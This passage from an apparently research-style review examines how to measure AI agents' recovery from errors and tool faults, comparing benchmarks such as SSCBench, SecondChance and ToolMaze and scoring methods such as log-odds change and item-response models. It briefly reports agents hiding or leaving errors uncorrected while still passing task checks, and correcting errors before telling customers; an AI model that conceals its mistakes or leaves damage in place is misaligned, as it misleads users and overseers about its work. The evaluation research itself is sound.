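Wang and colleagues also gave agents only functions that could not answer the question. Llama 3.3 was fairly willing to give up, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Giving up and saying so is the right response to an impossible task, but it does not count towards a recovery rate. Similarly, in the headline rates in *SecondChance*, an agent that reports an irreparable error scores no better than one that hides it.

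### Whether the agent saw the evidence

An agent can't fairly be blamed for missing an error that its tools could not reveal. *SSCBench* therefore includes a fault only if the researchers can show a permitted series of actions that would expose it before the agent first uses the false information. These actions can rely only on what the agent already knows or can look up. The researchers ran the benchmark's 120 cases 1,191 times with five models, each of which had first solved the task without the fault.

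In one type of fault, an airline's booking system reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. The agent can discover this by opening the reservation again. In the main analysis of 141 runs, agents took the false report as true in 101:

- In 17 runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation.
- In 27 runs, it saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false report.
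- In 57 runs, it never saw it.

Agents acted against evidence they already had in only 17 of the 101 runs. In the other 84, they had not looked up the evidence in time, although one lookup would have been enough.

Whether agents checked the reservation depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the real reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30. Checking also depended on the interface. With a cue to read the reservation back, agents saw it in time in 54 of 115 runs and accepted the false report in 76. Without the cue, they never saw it in time and accepted the false report in all 115. A recovery score on this fault would partly measure how well the interface prompts agents to check.

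An agent may overlook evidence that is in view. Another fault changed the return date of a round trip to one before the outbound flight. The outbound date was in the same record, yet agents used the false return date in all 149 runs. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the evidence was available, whether it appeared in the agent's history and whether the agent acted on it.

Late evidence can still change what an agent says. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the report, it no longer endorsed the false claim by the end of the run. This does not show that the agent repaired any harm it had already done.

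### Telling the agent about its error

Another way to find out why an agent fails is to give it the missing information. *SecondChance* tests each checkpoint with four levels of help:

- Unaided: the agent simply continues.
- Notified: a one-sentence note tells it that an earlier action was a mistake.
- Localized: the note also identifies the action.
- Plan-assisted: the agent learns what the action changed, how to undo it if the researchers have verified a way, and when to involve the user.

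The main study tested 12 models in 5,760 continuations. A run counts as a "complete recovery" only if, by the end, the agent has corrected the error, left protected information intact and passed the original task's own check. In tasks with a simulated customer, the agent must also have achieved what the customer asked for, followed the company's policy, made no false claims and told the customer about the error, either before or after correcting it.

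These are the shares of runs in which models corrected the error and, after the slash, completed the recovery:

| Model | Unaided | Notified | Localized | Plan-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 5% |

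GPT-6.1-sol did not run the AppWorld tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the two open-weight models.

Telling most models that there was an error, or even which action caused it, made almost no difference, so failing to notice the error cannot have been their only problem. Apparently they either could not work out from the history what to undo or did not act on it. Hints had a modest effect in desktop work too. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports that the strongest hints raised recovery from 4.5% to 10.0%.

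A plan helped much more, but agents with a plan still corrected some kinds of error more often than others. Among the BFCL errors with a demonstrated fix, they corrected 57 of 156 unwanted changes elsewhere in the system, 11 of 48 changes to the wrong item, and 2 of 24 wrong values.

### Making the repair for the agent

None of this shows whether the agents could have finished the tasks without the error, so the researchers ran controls on 18 BFCL checkpoints with ten open-weight models, for a total of 180 matched cases. In one control, the plan also listed the exact function calls that would correct the error, and the agent only had to make them. In another, the testing software made the calls itself and added them to the agent's history. The researchers also looked up how the same models had done on the same tasks from a clean start.

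| Condition | Error corrected at the end | Complete recoveries or successes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 4 | 3 |
| Repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Plan with exact calls | 74 | 33 |
| Correction already made | 163 | 83 |
| Clean start | no error to correct | 64 |

Complete recoveries rose from 3 of 180 cases unaided to 27 of 180 with a repair plan, a gain of 13.3 percentage points that comes from knowing what went wrong and how to undo it. No interval is reported for these cases, but in the main study, which had 12 models and one more checkpoint, the gain was 13.2 points with a 95% interval of 5.6 to 22.2. The effect is therefore real on tasks like these, though its size is uncertain.

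With the **repair plan and exact calls**, the agent no longer has to choose the right functions and fill in the details. This added 26 corrections, or 14.4 points (interval 5.8 to 23.5), but only six complete recoveries, or 3.3 points (interval −1.2 to 8.2). The increase in recoveries could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero.

Even when agents were given the exact calls needed for the repair, the error was still in place at the end of 106 of the 180 cases. When the software made those calls instead, complete recoveries rose from 33 to 83. This difference mostly reflects agents' failure to carry out the repair, but not entirely, because the agent also saw a different history and no longer had a plan to follow. The researchers report an interval only for the comparison between software-made repairs and unaided runs, a gain of 44.4 percentage points (30.0 to 60.0).

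Agents succeeded 83 times when the error had already been corrected and 64 times from a clean start. If the error had left lasting confusion, they should have done worse after the correction. But the interval for the difference puts clean starts anywhere from 25.3 points worse to 2.0 points better, so there may be no real difference.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the clean starts. They presumably had to get every request right, while the corrected runs were graded only on the requests from the error onward. The clean starts also come from the same pool of attempts that produced the errors, so one of the ten for each checkpoint is probably the failed attempt itself, which would put 18 failures in the clean-start row. If those 18 runs had instead succeeded at the same rate as the other 162, about seven would have succeeded, closing over a third of the gap.

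The controls give a rough estimate of how many failures came from not repairing the error. Without help, agents failed in 177 of 180 cases. With the error already corrected, they still failed in 97, so more than half of the failures would probably have happened even if the agents had repaired it. The remaining 80 or so are failures to repair the error, and these are the ones a recovery score should count.

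The chance of finishing after a correction also stayed fairly constant. Agents finished 27 of the 48 tasks (56%) where they corrected the error with a plan, 33 of the 74 (45%) where they corrected it with the exact calls, and 83 of the 163 (51%) where the software corrected it. Some of the failures involved new damage. In 20 runs, the agent undid the software's correction, and in 17 of those the error was still there at the end.

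These results come from 18 checkpoints in one benchmark and from open-weight models weaker than the best current ones. Stronger agents may fail fewer tasks because of the ordinary work and more because they can't repair the error, or the reverse.

Bang and colleagues repaired errors perfectly in desktop tasks by returning the agent to an earlier state. They took OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to find the first error in each run. They then restarted the agent from the beginning of the task, the step before the error, a random earlier step, or a step that a language model chose.

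With the same number of attempts, the agent succeeded more often from every intermediate starting point than from the beginning. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two attempts, and it shrank as repeated fresh starts gave the agent more chances to succeed by luck. Even restarting from a random earlier step worked better than starting over, so some of the benefit probably comes from keeping correct work rather than from choosing exactly the right step.

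EvoCUA did not measurably benefit when it had to restore the earlier state itself. Its success rate on OSWorld was 54.9% without the recovery procedure and 51.6% with it. Each figure is the average of two runs, and results varied by several points between runs, so the drop may be chance. The same agent did benefit when the earlier state was restored perfectly, which suggests that the repair is the weak step.

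### Completing the task without correcting the error

An agent can also complete a task without repairing the original error. In *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 successful continuations in AppWorld left errors such as duplicate payments uncorrected.

The contrast is sharpest on 18 telecom checkpoints, all with a demonstrated fix. In 17 of them, the earlier agent had acted on the wrong item, for example by enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Each model ran every checkpoint three times at each level of help, for 54 runs:

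| Help | GPT-5.5: passed task | GPT-5.5: corrected error | GPT-6.1-sol: passed task | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 36 | 0 | 50 | 27 |
| Notified | 37 | 0 | 51 | 33 |
| Localized | 34 | 1 | 48 | 38 |
| Plan-assisted | 40 | 29 | 49 | 49 |

Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the task check in two-thirds of its runs but never corrected the error. The check evidently tests whether the customer's problem is solved and can miss a change left on another line. Task scores barely moved as the help increased, even though corrections rose from 0 to 29 for GPT-5.5 and from 27 to 49 for GPT-6.1-sol. An evaluator who measured only task success would have missed nearly all of the improvement in error correction.

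GPT-5.5 corrected the error in over half of its runs when given a plan, so it could often carry out the repair. But when it was told only which action was wrong, it corrected the error just once. Its main difficulty was therefore between locating the error and making the repair, perhaps in working out what the action had changed or in deciding to reverse it.

The 54 runs cover only 14 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 0 to 27. The comparison does not show that recovery is a separate skill, because GPT-6.1-sol was also better at the tasks themselves.

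The definition of recovery matters as much as the choice of model. GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 recoveries unaided, 27 with a notice, 32 with the error's location and 44 with a plan. Under a stricter rule, which requires the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it, the numbers are 9, 7, 2 and 43. Giving the agent the location lowered its score under the stricter rule because it usually fixed the error before telling the customer. With a plan, it nearly always asked first, but the plan included an instruction to do so.

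## Choosing a recovery score

An evaluator who runs an agent on the same tasks with and without an injected fault gets a clean success rate, c, and a success rate with the fault, f. The evaluator can combine them by subtraction, division or a more elaborate formula, and the choice can greatly change how the same agents rank. ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, gives a good example.

### How ToolMaze tests recovery

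Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze from 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking share prices, booking flights and controlling lights at home. It has 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

- Level 1 tasks are a single chain of tools with no alternatives.
- Level 2 tasks include a step that another tool, or several smaller tools together, could also perform.
- Level 3 tasks include a step that two different sequences of tools could perform.
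- Level 4 tasks are longer and include at least two steps with alternatives.

Each agent attempts every task once without a fault and once with each of four faults, for 2,000 runs. Some faults come with an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". Others silently return a bad result, such as a negative price. Either kind can be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. If several tools could do a step, the fault occurs in whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by happening to pick another tool.

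The benchmark has two scores for recovery. The Perturbation Recovery Rate (PRR) is:

PRR = runs in which the agent recovered / runs in which it met the fault

"Recovered" here means the agent responded validly to the fault, by retrying, taking another route, or stopping when no route was left. The agent doesn't have to complete the task.

Recovery Cost (RC) measures wasted effort. For a run that meets the fault and completes the task:

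cost = 1 − (fewest tool calls needed after the fault / tool calls made after the fault)

If four calls would have been enough and the agent made five, the run scores 0.2. A run that encounters the fault and fails the task scores 1, and a run that never encounters the fault scores 0. RC is the average of these scores over all runs, so lower is better.

### The candidate scores

PRR is one version of the first score in this table. The others start from c and f.

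| Score | Formula | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery given exposure | recoveries / runs that met the fault | Runs in which the fault never occurred | Each agent's behaviour decides which of its runs count |
| Drop | c − f | General skill, if the fault costs every agent the same number of points | An agent that rarely succeeds has little to lose |
| Share retained | f / c | General skill, if getting past the fault is a separate hurdle | It is unstable when c is low |
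| Change in log-odds | ln(f / (1 − f)) − ln(c / (1 − c)) | General skill, if the fault simply makes tasks harder | It is undefined at 0% and 100% |
| Residual | f − (f predicted from c) | Whatever clean success predicts across a group of agents | It depends on the group and on the clean test |
| Item-response model | Separate estimates of skill and recovery for each agent | General skill and the difficulty of each task | It needs a lot of data and an assumed formula |

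The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The share retained equals the conditional recovery rate only if the agent never succeeds with the fault on a task it failed without the fault.

Here are the scores of four models in ToolMaze for temporary faults with an error message. Scores for these faults are the easiest to interpret, because calling the tool again is enough to get past the fault and success always means completing the task. By contrast, when a level 1 task has a permanent fault, the benchmark counts stopping and reporting the problem as a success.

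| Score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.5-397B | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 77.00% | 69.75% | 75.75% | 42.00% | Claude, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Success with the fault | 49.00% | 68.00% | 60.00% | 42.25% | DeepSeek, GLM, Claude, Qwen |
| Drop in points | 28.00 | 1.75 | 15.75 | −0.25 | Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Claude |
| Share retained | 63.6% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 100.6% | Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Claude |
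| Change in log-odds | −1.25 | −0.08 | −0.73 | +0.01 | Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Claude |
| Residual in points | −12.8 | +11.1 | −0.9 | +1.2 | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Claude |
| PRR | 59.7% | 84.7% | 67.2% | 78.0% | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Claude |
| RC | 49.0% | 30.0% | 37.9% | 31.6% | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Claude |

The residuals come from a line fitted to all nine models in the study. There is no item-response row because that method needs the result of every run.

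Claude has the best clean score and the worst score on every measure meant to isolate recovery. It recovered from only about 60% of the faults it met, even though a second call would have worked. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a failing model called the broken tool once, did not retry it and left the rest of the task incomplete.

Qwen, by contrast, ranks last on success with the fault but first on the drop. It didn't recover from 22% of the faults it met, yet its success rate stayed the same, presumably because most of those faults occurred in runs that would have failed anyway. A weak agent has many such runs, so its success rate may drop very little even when it often fails to recover.

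Qwen leads DeepSeek by only 2 points on the drop, which could easily be chance. The study reports two clean scores for each model, one alongside each of the two prompts it tested. Both sets of clean runs appear to have used the standard prompt, so the second set is effectively a repeat. Each model's two scores differ by 0.75 to 3.5 points.

### Runs that never meet the fault

The RC scores also make Qwen look better than it should. Its PRR on level 2 tasks is 68.33%, and with at most 100 runs, that must be 41 recoveries from 60 faults. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek encountered the fault in 94 runs and GLM in 95. In the other 40 runs, Qwen never called the tool that would have failed, probably because it skipped that step or stopped before reaching it. Each of those runs still counts as zero, the best possible score, in Qwen's average RC.

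Counting only the runs that met the fault moves Qwen from first place to last:

| Level 2 tasks | Runs that met the fault | Published RC | RC over those runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60 | 22.9% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 24.5% | 26.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95 | 28.5% | 30.0% |

RC also takes its maximum value of 1 whenever the agent meets the fault and then fails the task, even if it handled the fault perfectly and made a mistake later. An evaluator who wants to measure efficiency should average RC over successful recoveries only and report failures separately.

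PRR avoids the first problem because it leaves out runs that never reached the fault. But it may still compare models on different sets of tasks. If Qwen stopped early on the harder level 2 tasks, its 60 faults came from an easier set than DeepSeek's 94.

### Points, shares and log-odds

The drop, the share retained and the change in log-odds all adjust for clean success, but each relies on a different assumption about what a fault does. Suppose two agents recover equally well but have clean success rates of 90% and 50%. A fault could affect them in at least two ways.

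It could make every task harder by the same amount, lowering each agent's log-odds of success by 1. Or it could be a separate hurdle that each agent gets past 80% of the time before carrying on as usual.

| Effect of the fault | Agent | Success with the fault | Drop | Share retained | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added difficulty | Stronger | 77% | 13 points | 85% | −1.00 |
| Added difficulty | Weaker | 27% | 23 points | 54% | −1.00 |
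| Separate hurdle | Stronger | 72% | 18 points | 80% | −1.25 |
| Separate hurdle | Weaker | 40% | 10 points | 80% | −0.41 |

If the fault adds difficulty, the log-odds score correctly shows that the agents are equal, but the share retained makes the weaker agent look much worse. If the fault is a separate hurdle, the share retained is correct, but the log-odds score makes the stronger agent look worse. The drop is wrong in both cases, making the weaker agent look worse in the first and the stronger agent look worse in the second.

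A temporary error message is probably closer to a separate hurdle, since the agent either calls the tool again or doesn't. A silent error that makes the rest of the task confusing may be closer to added difficulty. An evaluator who can't tell which description fits should calculate both scores. If both give the same result, as they do for the ranking of the four ToolMaze models, the choice matters less.

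The drop in success rate is especially misleading when a fault makes nearly all models fail. With temporary silent faults, Claude's success rate fell to 5.75% and Qwen's to 3.25%. Claude's drop was larger, at 71 points versus 39, mainly because it succeeded more often without faults. The two models retained almost the same share of their fault-free success rates, 7.5% for Claude and 7.7% for Qwen. DeepSeek retained more, at 17.2%.

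Log-odds can also help check whether a low starting point explains a result. Zhu and colleagues compared faults with and without an error message, using a prompt that warned of failures. Without the message, average PRR across the nine models fell by 53.75 points for temporary faults (from 81.44% to 27.69%) and by 20.54 points for permanent ones (from 38.12% to 17.58%). They attributed the smaller drop to a floor effect, meaning that a score of 38% has less room to fall.

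But the gaps are 2.4 and 1.1 in log-odds, so the first is still more than twice as large, and the floor can't explain much of the difference. A better explanation may be that getting past a temporary fault takes little more than noticing it, so removing the error message removes most of the recoveries. With a permanent fault, the agent also has to find another route, and many fail to do that even when the error message is clear.

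### Comparing an agent with the general trend

An evaluator can compare success rates with and without faults across many agents, and find which agents do better under faults than the trend predicts, without assuming how a fault works. This method comes from research on image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on standard photographs and on sets that differed from them.

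They give the example of one model that goes from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new test, but it also started higher and lost more. To separate robustness from accuracy, they fit a line to ordinary models and calculate:

predicted f: ln(f / (1 − f)) = w × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

residual = actual f − predicted f

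Fitting the line to the nine ToolMaze models on temporary faults with an error message gives a w of 0.55 and a b of −0.18. The line predicts 61.8% for Claude, which got 49.0%, so its residual is −12.8 points.

The residual is not very informative unless the trend is strong. On one of the photograph tests, the line explained nearly all the variation between ordinary models. In ToolMaze it explains about half, and each model affects the line it is compared with. For example, leaving Claude out of the fit moves its residual from −12.8 to −17.3 points. The residuals of GLM and Qwen, −0.9 and +1.2, are too close to zero to rank.

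A single straight line can also fit the data poorly. One of the photograph sets contained only images that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while stronger ones improved steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines. A recovery test built from one agent's failures, like Recovery-Bench, could produce the same pattern.

The choice of clean test also affects which models look robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on one of two photo collections, ImageNet or YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the clean test used photographs from the other group's collection. A model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower result for it,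 and its actual result looks impressive by comparison.

Their remedy is to predict f from both clean tests at once. In a similar comparison involving a third collection, CIFAR-10, this cut the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models on one test from 3.91 points to 0.56. Agent evaluators can mostly avoid the problem by running clean and faulted versions of the same tasks, and should be careful about taking the clean score from a different benchmark.

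Finally, a high residual doesn't make an agent a good choice. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average residual of +6.7 points on a test using video frames. But for one common design, the attack-resistant versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. Their clean accuracy had fallen so far that even a poor result was above the prediction.

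### Separate numbers for skill and recovery

An item-response model estimates ability and difficulty together from individual results. Researchers in education developed these models to analyse exams. In the simplest version, each agent has one skill level, θ, and each task has a difficulty, b:

chance of success in a clean run = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An agent whose skill equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. To measure recovery, an evaluator could give each agent a second number, r, and each fault a difficulty, d. There are two natural ways to combine them:

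- Added difficulty: chance of success with the fault = σ(θ − b + r − d)
- Separate hurdle: chance of success with the fault = σ(θ − b) × σ(r − d)

High general skill can make up for poor recovery under the first formula, but under the second the agent needs both. For a single task, the change in log-odds equals r − d under the first formula, and the share retained equals σ(r − d) under the second. The item-response model therefore makes the same assumptions as the simple scores, but it also allows for tasks of different difficulty and lets the evaluator test which formula fits better.

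Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, made this kind of comparison for planning. They gave 11 small and medium-sized models 1,040 questions, such as which actions are possible now and whether a goal can ever be reached, and predicted results they had held out of the fit:

| Model of ability | Held-out results predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% |
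| Two abilities that can make up for each other | 84.7% |
| Two abilities that are both required | 86.1% |

The improvement is small, but it appears only in the version that requires both abilities. Huang and colleagues also compared the versions using AIC and BIC, two measures that penalise extra parameters, and that version scored better on both. The BIC result is fragile because the penalty grows with the sample size, and the published values correspond to a sample of only nine. With ten or more, a single-ability version would score better on BIC. The evidence for two abilities therefore comes mainly from AIC and the held-out predictions.

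An evaluator could test for differences in recovery by fitting the model twice, once with the same r for every agent and once with a separate r for each. If the separate values predict new runs better, the agents differ in recovery by more than their general skill explains. The test needs a lot of data. With nine agents and one run per condition, each ToolMaze task would supply only nine clean and nine faulted results, so the evaluator would have to assume that all faults of one kind are equally hard.

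### Adding the cost of recovery

None of the scores based on c and f reflects how much work the agent did. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose Expected Recovery Regret (ERR), which does:

ERR = expected loss of this agent − expected loss of the best possible way of recovering

An agent incurs a loss of 1 at each step that ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller charge for the text it processed. Each later step counts 10% less than the one before. Nobody knows the best possible way of recovering, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu derive an approximation from two things an evaluator can measure:

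efficiency score = R / (1 + 0.5 × C)

ERR ≈ 10 × (1 − efficiency score)

R is the share of faulted runs that complete the task, and C is the cost of recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that completes 80% of its faulted runs with a C of 0.4 has an efficiency score of 0.67 and an ERR of about 3.3. If C were 0, its ERR would be 2.0.

In tests of five recovery methods on models with 8–32 billion parameters, the formula predicted regret to within 5% of the values the researchers report. It predicted 6.88 for the weakest method, compared with 7.17 observed, and 1.86 for the strongest, compared with 1.87 observed.

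However, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say they measured regret against the best of the methods they tested, so the best method should have a regret of zero. The lowest observed figure they report is 1.87. Until they explain this, the close match is hard to interpret.

ERR also doesn't adjust for general skill. An agent that completes 60% of tasks with or without the fault, at negligible cost, would get an ERR of 4.0 even though the fault did no harm. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing recovery methods on one model than to comparing models.

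### What the prompt contributes

Zhu and colleagues also ran every fault with a different prompt. In it, they warned the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data, told it to check whether results made sense, and mentioned that different combinations of tools might work. With temporary error messages, Claude's success rate rose from 49.00% to 75.50%, its PRR rose from 59.7% to 90.6%, and its drop almost disappeared.

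| Success with the fault | Standard prompt | Prompt that warns of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.00% | 75.50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.00% | 71.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.00% | 66.25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.25% | 48.75% |

With the warning, Claude goes from third place to first, so it could evidently handle these faults but often didn't with the standard prompt. The standard-prompt score is a fair measure of Claude's default behavior but a poor measure of its ability. The warning helped less with temporary silent faults, where Claude's success rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, far below its clean score.

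When given the warning, DeepSeek and Qwen did better with the fault than in their clean runs. Faults presumably don't help, so the prompt may have improved their ordinary work as well. An evaluator should use the same prompt in the clean and faulted runs, or the difference between the results will include the effect of the prompt.

Software around the agent can have a similar effect. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) added a program that checks tool results for signs of silent errors, such as a price below zero. When it finds one, it attaches a warning and a list of tools the agent already has that could help. Across four models and 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

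The list of tools mattered more than the warning. In separate tests, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and adding the list back restored the gain. Explaining the problem in more detail made no measurable difference. The agents already had a general instruction about faults, so alerting them wasn't enough. A recovery score therefore describes an agent together with its prompt and tools, and two scores are comparable only if the prompt and tools are the same.

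### Does recovery lag behind as models grow?

Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery is a distinct capability, partly because it improves more slowly with model size than clean success does. Across six open-weight models, clean success rose by 17.85 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, 3.66 times the 4.88-point rise in PRR averaged over all four faults.

Part of this ratio comes from measuring progress in percentage points. Raising the log-odds by 1 moves a score from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but moves a score of 5% to 12.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. A skill that starts at 5% can therefore appear to improve a third as fast as one that starts at 50%, even when the log-odds of both rise at the same rate.

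ToolMaze's recovery scores are not all that low. With the standard prompt, the six models' average PRR was:

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| With an error message | 72% | 28% |
| Silent | 10% | 9% |

Their average clean success was 55%. A small step in log-odds raises a score p by roughly p × (1 − p) times the step. That factor is 0.25 for clean success and averages 0.14 over the four faults. Equal progress in log-odds would therefore produce a ratio of about 1.7, or about 1.5 with the prompt that warns of failures. Zhu and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the comparison, but a gap of 2.1 to 2.4 times remains either way.

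Some of the remaining gap could arise because clean success covers a whole task, while PRR covers the response to a fault. Suppose an agent's reliability at each step rises from 90% to 95%. Its chance of completing an eight-step task then rises from 43% to 66%, but its chance of completing a one-step recovery rises by only 5 points.

The evidence that size is responsible is also weak. Three of the six models are from the Qwen family:

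| Model | Parameters | Clean success | PRR, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 42.25% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 41.50% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 42.00% | 29.6% |

Neither score changes much, although the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The trend across all six must come largely from differences between Qwen and the models of other companies, which also differ in training data and methods. The study gives no margin of error for the ratio, and it doesn't show that recovery is a separate capability or that larger models won't get better at it.

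### When a difference is mostly noise

Subtracting one score from another removes what they have in common, which is the point of the exercise, but it keeps the random error in both. Reliability is the share of the variation between agents that comes from real differences. If both tests have the same spread of scores, the reliability of the difference between them is:

reliability of the difference = (reliability of test 1 + reliability of test 2 − 2 × correlation) / (2 − 2 × correlation)

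Suppose clean and faulted success each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80. The formula gives:

(0.90 + 0.90 − 1.60) / (2 − 1.60) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

If each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.10 is error, the difference between them has a variance of 2 − 1.60 = 0.40, where 1.60 is twice their covariance. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.20. Half of the variance in the recovery score is therefore noise, even though both tests are very reliable.

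Psychologists have had this problem with the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The usual score is how much longer they take when the word and the colour conflict. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for the separate reaction times, but 0.02 to 0.25 for the difference scores and the residuals. Switching from a difference to a residual therefore doesn't solve the problem.

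A fault can have a large and consistent average effect and still be useless for ranking agents. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone similarly, because the average effect is then easy to reproduce. But ranking people requires a task that affects them differently. If a fault lowers every agent's success by exactly 30 points, it is clearly harmful, but any differences in the measured drops are noise. As *Beyond classical metrics* points out, low reliability in such a case doesn't mean that the measurements are bad, because there may be no real differences to find.

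Difference scores can still be reliable, however. In *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, Mohiyeddini (2026) argues against relying on them but accepts that they can work when true change varies a lot between people. If the two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and their correlation is 0.50 instead of 0.80, the difference has a reliability of 0.80.

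The ToolMaze drops for temporary error messages are a favourable case because some models lose almost nothing and others lose a great deal. The nine models' drops have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The repeated clean scores suggest that random variation between runs adds about 2 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.96 on these tasks. Reliability would be lower on a new set of tasks, and much lower among agents that all retry failed calls.

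### Numbers to report together

No single score is safe to use alone. An evaluator comparing agents on recovery should publish:

- Clean and faulted success on the same tasks with the same prompt, along with the number of tasks and runs. Readers can then calculate the drop, the share retained and the change in log-odds themselves.
- The share of runs that met the fault, and among those, the share in which the agent corrected or got around it and the share in which it also completed the task.
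- The share retained and the change in log-odds, each with a margin of error that allows for the choice of tasks. If the two scores rank the agents differently, the ranking depends on an assumption about how the fault works.
- Separate results for each kind of fault. An average over ToolMaze's four faults would combine a PRR of 72% with one of 9%.
- The number of extra tool calls in successful recoveries.
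- Results with and without a warning that tools may fail, to distinguish what an agent can do from what it does by default.
- The results of a complete repeat of the clean and faulted runs, so that readers can see whether the differences between agents are larger than the differences between one agent's own attempts.

Residuals are worth adding when there are results for dozens of agents and clean success closely predicts faulted success. An item-response model is worth the effort when there are also enough runs to estimate the difficulty of individual tasks and faults.

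## Whether agents that do better on clean tasks also recover better

If recovery is a distinct capability, agents should differ in it consistently. An agent that recovers better on desktop tasks than its clean success rate predicts should also do so on customer service tasks. Clean success rate and recovery score together should also predict performance on long tasks better than clean success rate alone.

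### Comparing several traits by several methods

Psychologists have a standard way to test claims like this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations between the scores. For agents, the traits could be recovery and general skill, and the methods could be desktop tasks and customer-service tasks. Each agent would then have four scores. These invented correlations show two possible outcomes:

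| Scores compared across agents | If recovery is separate | If one general skill drives everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in one setting and recovery in the other | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recovery in one setting and clean success in the other | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Recovery and clean success in the same setting | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The two recovery scores should correlate more strongly with each other than recovery correlates with clean success, either within one setting or across settings. The correlation within one setting is harder to exceed, because scores that share tasks, software and a grader tend to correlate for that reason alone. In the right-hand column, the recovery scores correlate with each other as strongly as in the left-hand column, but they also correlate with clean success.

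Agreement between two tests of the same trait is the easiest of these conditions to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied all three conditions to language models that play users with assigned personalities. Of 360 tests, 99% showed agreement between methods, but only 68% met all three.

An evaluator can also ask how far two recovery scores agree once clean success is taken into account. This is their partial correlation:

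partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

If two recovery scores each correlate with clean success at 0.80, general skill alone would make them correlate with each other at 0.64, and their partial correlation controlling for clean success would be zero. If they correlate with each other at 0.80 instead, the partial correlation is 0.44.

A noisy clean test can make recovery look like a separate skill when it isn't. Suppose there is only one general skill, each recovery score correlates with it at 0.90, and the clean test has a reliability of 0.80. The recovery scores will then correlate with each other at 0.81 and with clean success at about 0.80, which leaves a partial correlation of 0.46 between them after controlling for clean success. Repeating the clean runs reduces this problem. Marsh and colleagues extend Campbell and Fiske's method with latent correlations,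 which estimate how strongly traits are related after allowing for measurement error.

### The nearest existing evidence

No published study appears to correlate agents' recovery scores across benchmarks. The correlation is also hard to calculate from published tables, because the benchmarks have few agents in common. GUI-RobustEval and OS-RecoveryEval, two of the most similar, share none.

Some results resemble the missing study but address a different question. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, reports a correlation of 0.81 between recovery and task success, but across 12 benchmarks rather than across agents. This correlation would arise if some benchmarks were easier than others for both ordinary actions and repairs.

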